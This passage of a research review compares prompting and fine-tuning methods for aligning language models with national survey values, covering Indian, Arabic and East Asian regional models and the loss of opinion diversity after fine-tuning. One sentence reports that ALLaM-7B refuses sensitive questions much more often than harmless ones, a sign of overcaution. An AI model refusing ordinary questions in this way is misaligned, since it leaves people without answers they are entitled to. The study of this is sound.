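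With no culture named, the original model's answers were closest to those of some North American and European countries. Naming the culture improved the match, but the paper shows the scores without a named culture only in a chart, so it is unclear how large that improvement was compared with the one point gained from training.

The one-point gain also depends on the amount of data. With a fifth of the examples, the trained model scored 65.52, which is below the untrained one. With about four times as many, it scored 67.53. Training a separate model for each of the 18 cultures gave an average score of 66.75, slightly worse than training one model on all of them. Luo and colleagues found even less benefit when they tried CultureSPA themselves. On Llama 3.1 8B, it added 0.36 points when the persona had one attribute, such as sex, and nothing when it had four. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the score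 by 1.77 points.

### Training on conversations from a larger model

Llama 3.1 70B generated Liu and colleagues' training conversations by playing both people in each scene. It may have information that the smaller models lack. A GPT-4 model filtered out bad conversations, leaving 509. The small models learned to continue each conversation from either person's side and to state the intention behind each remark, including whether it followed from a cultural expectation, such as a guard's courtesy towards an older visitor.

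The role-play instructions drew on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, so the conversations may contain some information from surveys, but only in a very general form.

Fine-tuning reduced the divergence from human answers in six of the seven models. The reduction was 0.090 for Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.043 for each of the two smallest Qwen models, and less than 0.025 for the two smaller Llama models and Mistral 7B. The share of individual answers that matched rose from 31.6% to 39.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 44.1% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

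Qwen2.5 7B was the best of the seven models before fine-tuning, and even then it did better on both measures than Llama 3.1 8B did after fine-tuning. A developer free to choose either model would have gained more by switching from Llama to Qwen than by fine-tuning Llama.

The comparison with the plain prompt also somewhat overstates the benefit of training. Anthropological prompting reduced Llama 3.1 8B's divergence to 0.569, and that figure is probably too high because it comes from only 50 personas. Training therefore improved on the best prompt by at most about 0.058. This is still a real advantage, and training also produced a much higher share of matching answers than any of the prompts.

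To find out what caused the improvement, Liu and colleagues replaced the conversations with other material and trained Llama 3.1 8B again.

| Training material | Divergence | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia pages about cultures | 0.601 | 32.4% |
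| Role-play about food, festivals and music | 0.613 | 31.5% |
| Social conversations, without the intentions | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |

Training on mathematics, which is unrelated to German or Japanese values, produced up to a fifth of the full reduction in divergence. Liu and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers, so mathematics could have this effect if almost any training makes the model refuse less often. Training on facts about a culture's food and festivals didn't help, which suggests that such facts are a poor guide to what its people think about family or authority.

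It is harder to tell whether the small model gained new information from the larger one. The quality of the source did matter, since conversations written by Qwen2.5 32B reduced the divergence only to 0.562, partly because fewer of them passed the filter. But in Luo and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning scored 81.35, just 0.1 points more than the 8B version. The larger model may not contain much more information about survey answers, and training on its conversations could have helped the smaller one use information it already had.

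### Why the training objective matters

Training on survey answers goes back to *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers used GPT-4 to rephrase 50 World Values Survey questions many times, then paired every version with the average answer from one of nine cultures. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on these data cost about $6 per culture. The fine-tuned models were tested mainly on recognising hate speech, spam and similar content, and did 8.1% better than GPT-3.5 on average. These tests don't show whether the models' own survey answers improved. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the rephrased questions with simulated conversations between people from different cultures.

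Luo and colleagues trained a model to give each group's most common survey answer, using a version of CultureLLM without the rephrased questions. The model's score on survey answers fell from 81.25 before training to 80.30. When they instead trained it on the full distribution of answers, using Cao and colleagues' method, the score rose to 84.49.

Training a model on the most common answer can make it match the population less closely, even if it learns that answer correctly. Suppose 60% of people choose option 1 on a four-option question and 40% choose option 2. A model that splits its answers equally between the two is 0.1 steps away from the population and scores 96.7. This training pushes the model towards always choosing option 1, which would put it 0.4 steps away and reduce its score to 86.7.

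Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Luo and colleagues tried one method, PPO, with a reward equal to the share of people who had given the model's answer. If p(y) is the share of people who choose answer y and q(y) is the probability that the model gives it, the average reward is

Σ q(y) p(y)

In the example, a model that matches the population receives a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always chooses option 1 receives 0.60. The reward therefore favours the less accurate model, and in the experiment the score fell to 80.42. The researchers also used another method, GRPO, to reward answers that the model gave less often than people did and penalise those it gave too often. This raised the score to 83.85. Direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns to prefer the more common of two answers, added only 0.31.

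All these methods used the same survey as training data. Someone who had tried only PPO or training on the most common answers could easily have concluded that fine-tuning adds nothing to a prompt.

ACE-Align, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, also uses differences between groups within a country. It takes two personas that differ in only one respect, such as living in a city or in the countryside. For each answer option, the researchers calculate how much the percentage changes between the two groups, both in the survey and in the model. They add up these changes along the answer scale, so that ΔF(k) is the total change for options 1 to k. Training then reduces the average gap between the two totals over all K options:

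(1/K) Σ |ΔF(k) in the model − ΔF(k) in the survey|

A model can learn the difference between two groups and still be wrong about both. If 40% of city dwellers and 60% of rural people agree with a statement, a model that predicts 70% and 90% has the right difference but is 30 points too high for each group. Luo and colleagues therefore train the model on the most common answers first and then on the differences.

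Each stage scored lower without the other. Training on the most common answers alone gave 80.30 and training on the differences alone gave 82.68, while using both gave 85.87. Perhaps the first stage moves the answers to the right part of the scale, and the second stops them from clustering on one option.

ACE-Align's lead over every prompt was statistically significant, but its 1.38-point lead over training on survey distributions was not, once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. So the evidence that survey training beats these prompts is much stronger than the evidence that ACE-Align is the best way to train on surveys.

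More detailed personas hardly changed these results. The simplest ones gave a country and one attribute, and the most detailed gave sex, education, marital status, and whether the person lived in a city. With all four attributes, the untrained model scored 80.60, anthropological prompting 80.76, training on survey distributions 83.79 and ACE-Align 85.42. Almost every method scored slightly lower than with one attribute, perhaps partly because each group has fewer real respondents, which makes the human percentages less reliable.

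ACE-Align raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 81.35 to 87.17, a somewhat larger gain than on the 8B version. None of the four studies trained a model with more than 70 billion weights, so it is uncertain how much the largest current models would gain.

### New surveys and new questions

The gains depend heavily on how similar the test is to the training data. Luo and colleagues tested ACE-Align on two surveys for the 11 countries outside Africa. With one-attribute personas, the average gain was 8.7 points on the part of the World Values Survey kept out of training, but only 3.7 points on the International Social Survey Programme.

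Training on survey distributions shows a similar pattern. With two-attribute personas, it added an average of 7.9 points in Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, where both training and testing used the World Values Survey. It added 1.8 in the other 11 countries, where testing used the other survey. The three African countries also started with much lower scores, so they had more room to improve. Still, the overall gain of about three points combines an easier test with a harder one, and 1.8 is probably the better estimate for new questions.

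Cao and colleagues tested new countries and new questions separately. They asked the model how someone from a given country would answer and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter. They trained the model to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the survey percentages, then measured the similarity between the two as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

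Fine-tuning raised average similarity for the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B from 0.613 to 0.823, an increase of 34%, but the starting point was unusually low. The base version scored 0.765 with the same prompt and 0.812 after fine-tuning. Post-training may have made the model put too much probability on a single answer, which fine-tuning then corrected.

A different prompt could also correct much of this. When Cao and colleagues asked the post-trained model to write down the percentage for each option, its similarity rose to 0.738, about 60% of the way to the fine-tuned result. The same request lowered the base model's similarity to 0.709, so the best prompt depends on the version of the model.

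Fine-tuning added only about 0.04 over the written percentages on questions that were not in the training data, and about 0.16 on questions that were, even though the test covered new countries. The base model's gain over its plain prompt was also much larger on the trained questions (0.09 to 0.10) than on the new ones (0.01 to 0.02). Knowing how 46 countries answered a question evidently helps a lot in predicting another country's answer.

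The simplest explanation is that the model learned the typical answers to each question. Cao and colleagues predicted the results directly from the average of the training countries and report a similarity of only about 0.51, which seems to count against this explanation. But that figure is surprisingly low, because their fine-tuned model scored about 0.83 on the same questions when they named the wrong country, and it then had little information to use except the typical answers.

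The model may also have learned where the popular answers appeared in the list. When the researchers shuffled the options, similarity fell by 0.06 to 0.08 on the trained questions and by about 0.02 on the new ones.

Some of the improvement carried over to a different survey. On questions from the Pew Research Center, the post-trained Llama model's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training data, and from 0.613 to 0.755 in countries left out of it. The gain was much smaller for Vicuna 7B, an older model, whose similarity rose from 0.690 to 0.725 in the training countries and from 0.668 to 0.709 in the others. The only comparison here was with the plain prompt, so a request for written percentages might again have produced part of the gain.

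### Naming the wrong country

A model can get closer to Peru's survey results without learning anything about Peru. For instance, it may have learned only that people rarely all choose the same answer. To test for this, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one and compared the model's answers with the original country's survey results.

| Model | Prompt, right country | Fine-tuned, random country | Fine-tuned, right country |
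|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

Averaged over the seven models, fine-tuning raised similarity by 0.109 when the prompt named the right country. When the prompt named a random country, the fine-tuned models still scored 0.082 higher than the original models had with the right country, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on naming the right country.

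Training made the models' answers depend more on the country named. Naming the right country instead of a random one improved results by an average of 0.005 before training and 0.026 afterwards. The test probably understates this effect somewhat, because the random country can be similar to the right one. If Colombia replaces Peru, the model may still give nearly the right answers for Peru.

The general improvement is as useful as the specific one to a social scientist who wants to estimate survey results. For someone who wants a model to express Peruvian rather than Colombian views, the specific improvement of 0.026 is more relevant, and it is much smaller than the headline gain.

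### Comparing training with survey answers in the prompt

A fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning on survey answers would put survey answers in the prompt too. Xu and colleagues came closest by adding five survey questions to the prompt, each with the target country's most common answer. They chose the questions worded most like the test question.

With the plain cultural prompt, these examples raised the original model's score from 66.22 to 67.33. Fine-tuning with CultureSPA, without the examples, raised it to 67.29. Developers can combine the two, and here the gains added up almost exactly, with the trained model scoring 68.45 when given the examples. Adding the instruction to compare cultures raised its score to 69.11, the highest in the study.

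The averages hide large differences between countries. Adding the examples raised Thailand's score by 7.2 points and China's by 5.5, but lowered the United States' by 5.3 and Australia's by 5.2. The model may already have predicted American opinion well enough that five loosely related answers only made its predictions worse. If so, examples would help most with countries whose opinions a model predicts poorly without them.

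The examples contained real survey answers and the training data didn't, so this still doesn't test the same information delivered in two ways. Luo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, by contrast, trained on survey answers but put none in the prompts. A fairer test would show the original model how people in several other countries answered a question, then compare its prediction for Kenya, say, with the fine-tuned model's. Since training helped most on questions with known answers from other countries, such a prompt might well close a good part of the gap.

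None of the four studies tested activation steering. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning didn't measure values, so it can't be used to place steering in the table.

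## Do nationally fine-tuned models hold local values when no country is named?

The evidence so far suggests that most nationally fine-tuned models don't hold local values when no country is named. Agarwal and colleagues tested six models built for India, using prompts that didn't mention the country, and all six were further from India on the cultural map than the average American is. The clearest exception is Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar. Its answers usually reflect the stance Arab readers expect on religion, family and similar subjects, even without cultural instructions in the prompt. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Fanar's developers tuned it with Arab culture in mind, while several of the Indian models were trained on instructions machine-translated from English.

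### Six Indian models on the cultural map

Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six models not designed for a particular region (Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Aya and GPT-4o). They asked each model each of the map's ten questions 100 times, using ten general descriptions such as "an average human being". The results therefore show the models' default values, though with a minimal persona.

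None of the twelve models landed in India's part of the map, which combines traditional values with survival values. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western countries on self-expression, and Gajendra was the reverse.

When the prompt described the respondent as an average person in India, the global models moved about 20% closer to India on average, but the Indian models moved only 6%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training made the Indian models more rigid. The Indian models may also just be worse at following such instructions. The global group includes GPT-4o, while two of the Indian models, Airavata and Gajendra, did little better than chance on an etiquette test even when the question stated the relevant rule.

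Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models towards the values of the United States. This also brought them 18% closer to India's values, because the United States is closer to India than the models were.

The comparison with Americans may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. As with GPT-4o and Finland, a model that nearly always gives its most probable answer can appear far from a country on the map even if it gives that country's most common answers. This matters less when comparing two models, since it affects both.

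### Opinions on which Indians and Americans differ

The second test used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American answers differ considerably. The researchers measured whether each model's answers were more similar to the Indian or the American ones. Here they used the probabilities a model gave to all the options, so they had to leave out GPT-4o.

All the global models tilted towards American opinion, as did the Indian models Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda. The other three Indian models were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's tilt was 22% of the largest possible. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, it gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. In the surveys, 63% of Americans but only 17% of Indians chose that answer, and 30% of Indians chose "very good".

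Prompts hardly changed the tilt. On a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian), describing the respondent as an average person in India changed it by 0.02 on average, and asking in Hindi changed it by 0.06.

### Comparing each model with the one it came from

Comparing Sarvam-M with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of Indian training, because the two models also differ in size, age, pretraining text and much else. Sarvam-M was the closest of the Indian models to India on the cultural map, but Mistral 3.1, the model its developers built it from, was closer still. Sarvam-M's relatively good position probably came from Mistral, and the Indian training moved it away from India.

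Agarwal and colleagues could make four comparisons of this kind. For each one, the table gives the original model's scores before the Indian model's. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the 94 opinion questions, with no country named. The last two columns give the share of correct answers about Indian customs and etiquette.

| Models | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Indian customs | Indian etiquette |
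|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |

The opinion scores are more favorable to regional training than the study's conclusions are. Similarity to Indian opinion rose in all four pairs, and in three of them it rose more than similarity to American opinion did. The average similarity between Indians and Americans on these questions is 0.48. Four of the six Indian models scored between 0.54 and 0.61 for similarity to Indian opinion, so on this test their answers were closer to Indian opinion than Americans' answers are.

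However, similarity to both countries rose each time, which could simply mean that the models became less certain. A model that divided its answers to the military question equally among the five recorded responses, which include refusing to answer, would have a similarity of about 0.86 to India and 0.54 to the United States (using base-2 logarithms), because Indian opinion on this question is widely spread. Sarvam-M's confident answer of "very bad" has a similarity to India of only a little over 0.2. Random guessing would therefore look like a strong Indian tilt on this question. Airavata's scores barely changed however the researchers asked the questions, as one would expect if its answers depended little on the questions' content.

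The paired models also differ in more than Indian training. Developers often fine-tune regional models from a base model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with the original developer's post-trained version, because base models answer survey questions poorly. In such cases, the comparison is between the original developer's post-training and post-training for India. It still removes most differences in pretraining, unlike a comparison between unrelated models.

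### Knowledge, etiquette and writing

The questions about customs and etiquette mention India or an Indian tradition, so they test what a model can do when given the context. All the models scored higher on American customs than Indian ones. The American questions might be easier, but comparing models before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem, and in those comparisons only Aryabhatta improved on Indian customs.

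The largest change is Sarvam-M's fall from 61% to 35% on etiquette. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it. When the question stated the rule, Mistral scored 78% and Sarvam-M 64%, so Sarvam-M had also become worse at applying a stated rule. There were only 29 Indian etiquette questions, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

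To see how the models behave in ordinary use, the researchers recruited 115 Indian participants to write four short texts each. Three were about a favourite festival, a favourite food and a public figure, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants wrote without help. The others received suggestions as they typed, from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that identified the user as Indian.

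Without that instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals it typically suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but when one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. With the instruction, every first suggestion was Indian. Sarvam-M could evidently name many Indian foods and celebrities, but its Indian training had not made it do so by default.

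The instruction had much less effect on the style of the suggestions. Sarvam-M still described food with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Texts written with GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.559 to texts written without help, compared with 0.575 for Sarvam-M and 0.578 for Sarvam-M with the instruction. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o was statistically significant but small, and adding the instruction made no significant difference.

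### What the Indian study can't separate

The developer of a national model may train it on text in local languages, teach it to follow instructions in those languages, and teach it local opinions. Agarwal and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not vary these steps one at a time.

The researchers did look at the developers' technical reports. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on instruction data machine-translated from English into Hindi or other Indian languages, with little text originally written in Hindi. The researchers suspect that such small amounts of data can't outweigh the mostly Western text used in pretraining. This is plausible, but another explanation fits equally well, which is that instructions for writing emails and summarising articles may contain hardly any Indian opinions, no matter how many instructions are used.

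The study is therefore good evidence that training a model to speak Hindi doesn't give it Indian values. But none of the developers appears to have fine-tuned a model on Indian values, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of doing that.

### Japanese, Korean and Southeast Asian models

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) tested five more regional models: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asia. It compared the models with Re³Culture, a new dataset of responses from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed Hofstede's survey and a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They also answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values behind each answer.

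The researchers measured each model's default values by telling it to use its own judgement "without adopting a culture or persona". They then asked it to answer from the perspective of the target culture, or as a person with a given demographic profile.

The default answers matched the four communities poorly. On the questionnaire of basic values, both kinds of role-play improved the match for regional and general models. If a Japanese model had already held typical Japanese values, telling it to answer as a Japanese person should have made little difference. Even with role-play, the models matched the full group of participants less closely than random samples of those participants did.

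The size of the improvement is hard to interpret for Japan and South Korea because Yao and colleagues analysed the default answers in English but the role-play answers in Japanese or Korean. Part of the change could come from the language. The Singapore answers were all in English, so they are the fairest test of the prompt. The improvement was less consistent on the concrete situations than on the questionnaires.

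Participants in this study answered twice, once with their own values and once with what they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the role-play answers were closer to these perceived expectations than to people's own values. A prompt that names Japan may therefore bring out the country's reputation more than the opinions of Japanese people.

The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B separately for individual countries on six kinds of data, including each country's most common World Values Survey answers. These models also matched people better when prompted to play a role, so training on local answers did not remove the need for the prompt. But the survey versions had only 222 to 258 examples per country, so they are a modest test of what survey training can do.

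### Models from China and Europe

Chinese companies pretrain many of their models from scratch, which should make the models more likely to acquire local values than fine-tuning would. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to moral questions with those of people in both countries, concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concluded the opposite, that models reflect the values of the country where they were made. That study scored responses to debate statements on Hofstede's dimensions, so the choice of test may explain the disagreement.

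There is some European evidence on local training data, although it comes from questions that named a country. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. They fine-tuned models from three continents, including the French company Mistral's, on general instructions in English, Dutch or Chinese. As in India, more text in the local language did not reliably improve the models' grasp of the local culture in tests with 10,000 to 200,000 English or Dutch examples.

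### An Arabic model whose default did change

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,623 Arabic questions on subjects where Arab and Western views tend to differ, such as religion, modesty, family honour and alcohol. Six models answered them with no further instructions. Three native speakers, usually from different regions, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was for an Arabic-speaking audience and explained their ratings.

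Fanar 2.0 scored 3.83, practically the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 at 3.84, and ahead of GPT-5 at 3.55. Raters criticised a secular or Western point of view in 28% of Gemini's low ratings and 33% of GPT-5's, but in only 6% of Fanar's. Fanar had the expected stance by default and lost points mainly for mistakes, such as misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet.

The researchers also ran an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, which the Indian study could not do. Fanar-1, the previous version, is Gemma 2 9B with additional pretraining on Arabic text and culturally aware instruction tuning. The researchers replaced that instruction tuning with UltraChat, a general set of conversations translated into Arabic, and did the same with the original Gemma. They scored the results with a model trained on the human ratings.

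| Pretraining | Developer's own tuning | Culturally neutral tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B with more Arabic text (Fanar-1) | 3.35 | 2.69 |

With the same neutral tuning, the additional Arabic pretraining improved the score by only 0.06 points. Fanar's own tuning improved it by 0.66 over the neutral tuning. Some of that gain is probably due to better data in general, because Gemma's own tuning also beat the neutral tuning, by 0.28. General quality therefore leaves about 0.38 points unexplained. The experiment didn't test Fanar's tuning on Gemma without the additional Arabic pretraining, so the tuning may have worked only because the model had already been trained on more Arabic.

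The test favours Fanar in some ways. Some of the researchers also work on Fanar, and 63% of the questions came from the logs of its chat service, where users had flagged the answers as inappropriate. The developers could have used the same complaints to improve the model. But the raters were native speakers from five regions, and they gave Gemini an equally high score.

A high rating also doesn't mean that a population agrees with the answer. A model that firmly states the traditional view may get a 5 even if many Arabs disagree with it. On each of the 50 most disputed answers, at least one rater gave a 1 and another a 5. Views also differ between Arab countries. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), the preferred answers about alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Some Arabic models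 may avoid taking a stance at all. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models in *The Alignment Veto*, and the Arabic model ALLaM-7B had the largest gap between its refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 percentage points.

A prompt could still achieve more than Fanar's training. The next table gives the scoring model's ratings with no instructions and with an instruction to answer in line with Arab values.

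| Model | No instructions | Instruction to follow Arab values |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2.0 | 3.86 | 3.99 |
| Allam-7B | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Jais-70B | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| GPT-5 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.92 | 4.57 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.83 | 3.37 |

The instruction put Gemini and GPT-5 ahead of all three Arabic models. Both are probably far larger than Fanar, so this doesn't show that prompting beats training on the same model. Fanar gained only 0.13, as one would expect if it already followed much of the instruction by default. Sarvam-M and the other Indian models also responded weakly to a country prompt, but their default answers were far from the target. A weak response to a prompt is therefore evidence of local values only if the model's default answers are also close to local ones.

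### Which stage of training sets the default

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when the expressed values of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families changed during post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, covering 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The questions assigned no persona, so the results describe the values the models express by default.

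Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers substantially, and early in training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share reached roughly its highest level after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

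The models were copying the stances in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and included these opinions unintentionally.

Preference optimisation usually changed much less. The reason is easiest to see in the formula for direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to reduce

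−log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

In this formula, c is the preferred answer and r is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers approve of divorce and the preferred one is just clearer, the model can reduce the loss by writing more clearly, without changing its stance on divorce. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers in two popular datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style.

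Much smaller effects are not always negligible. With one of these datasets, PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, raised support for action on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a simpler relative of direct preference optimisation, raised it by 27.

To test their explanation, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left support unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers. Weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. When the opposing answer was preferred, direct preference optimisation moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration, since the model had rarely done so before.

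These results may explain why translated instructions would fail to produce an Indian default. Translating an English dataset into Hindi keeps most of its opinions, and a model trained on it would probably copy them. This is an inference, because Bhatia and colleagues did not test translated data or compare their models with any country's population, though the experiment with Fanar-1 is consistent with it. A developer who wants a Thai default would do better to include Thai answers to value questions in supervised fine-tuning, without naming Thailand in the questions. Preference training could reinforce the Thai views if the preferred and rejected answers disagree.

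## What happens to differences of opinion after prompting and after fine-tuning?

When a model simulates many people, the simulated people usually agree more than real people do. Persona prompts already have this effect, and fine-tuning on survey answers often makes it stronger, even as the model's answers match the survey better. Whether this disagreement is lost depends on what the training rewards, how much data there is, and whether researchers record only the model's most probable answer.

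A simple example shows how the match can improve while disagreement disappears. Suppose people in two countries answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first country, half choose 4 and half choose 8, so the average is 6. In the second, half choose 6 and half choose 10, so the average is 8. Before training, a model answers 1 or 5 equally often for people in the first country, and 3 or 7 equally often for people in the second. It has the right amount of disagreement within each country and the right difference between them, but both averages are 3 points too low.

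After training, the model answers 7 for everyone. Both averages are now off by only 1, and the Wasserstein distance falls from 3 to 2. But the model's answers no longer show any disagreement within either country or any difference between the two.

### What prompts do before any training

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 55 World Values Survey questions, first with no information about the user and then with persona prompts that gave the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 real respondents. In five of the models, the details raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's by 0.03 to 0.27.

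In 55% to 83% of cases, the same five models gave answers closer to the centre of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were. The figure is about 50% for real people and for models without a profile. GPT-5.1 reached 81%.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. A model given only someone's age and education has no information about how that person differs from others of the same age and education, so its best guess lies near the centre of the group. A model that gave everyone the group's median answers would score 100%. But a simulated population made of such guesses will be too uniform. Qwen2.5-7B also didn't become more accurate when given a profile. Its correlation fell from 0.599 to 0.550, and 69% of its answer sets were still closer to the centre than the respondents' own.

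Prompts can also exaggerate or shrink the differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated 300 respondents in each of six countries and asked them six questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far each country's answers were from the six-country average, then divided the result by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means the countries differ as much as they do in reality. When the prompt named only the country, the four models they tested scored between 184% and 461%. With detailed personas, which described a person's background, personality, beliefs and lifestyle, the models scored between 14% and 28%.

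Naming a country in the prompt can exaggerate differences between countries if the model nearly always gives each country's most common answer. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another agree with a statement, the model would have nearly everyone in the first country agree and nearly everyone in the second disagree, which turns a difference of 10 points into one of almost 100. The detailed personas reduced the differences, partly because the researchers drew the personal details from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans led similar lives.

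Yet the detailed personas often matched each country's answers better. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.085 with detailed personas and 0.247 with only the country's name. Someone choosing between the two prompts by fit would have picked the one that removed most of the difference between countries.

Disagreement within countries also shrinks. Abels and colleagues found that simulated answers varied much less than human ones, even with personas built from people's survey answers. They corrected this after the model had answered, by changing the probability p of each answer r to

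q(r) ∝ p(r)^(1/T) · e^(βr)

Setting T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and β shifts them back so that the average answer stays the same. T was chosen for each question using the other questions in the survey, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The correction needs some human data but no fine-tuning. It works because the models had given the less common answers some probability, which researchers miss if they record only the most probable answer.

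*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that persona prompts work better on questions where people largely agree. This would make sense if the prompts mainly elicit a group's typical answer.

### Six models before and after fine-tuning

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested six models with 4 to 9 billion weights. They measured how closely the models' answers matched people's and how much the simulated respondents disagreed with one another. They simulated 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China and New Zealand. Every prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, so all the answers involve cultural prompting. The 31 questions covered trust, immigration, religion, politics and similar subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on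 answers that 20 other people in each country had given to questions on the same topics.

Their alignment score gives partial credit for answers close to the respondent's own, like AlKhamissi and colleagues' soft score. Their diversity score uses the same formula to compare two simulated people from different countries:

diversity = 100 × average of (1 − soft score between their answers)

It is 0 if everyone gives the same answers. Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity collapsed.

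| Measure | Real people | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different answers used per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |
| Share choosing the most common human answer | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |

The models had already lost much of their diversity before fine-tuning, which fits the other evidence on persona prompts. Fine-tuning then removed most of what was left. The last column includes figures from a second round of training that left out American and Australian answers. It reduced diversity about as much, so those answers did not cause the loss.

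After fine-tuning on all 14 countries, Gemma 2 settled on one answer per question for almost everyone, using an average of 1.07 different answers. It gave the most common human answer only 48% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that fine-tuned models settle on the majority's answer.

When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, about 54% of people said "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe choice because most people's answers are close to it. But "trust somewhat" would have received a higher alignment score, because an answer that more than half of people give is always the closest to everyone's answers on average.

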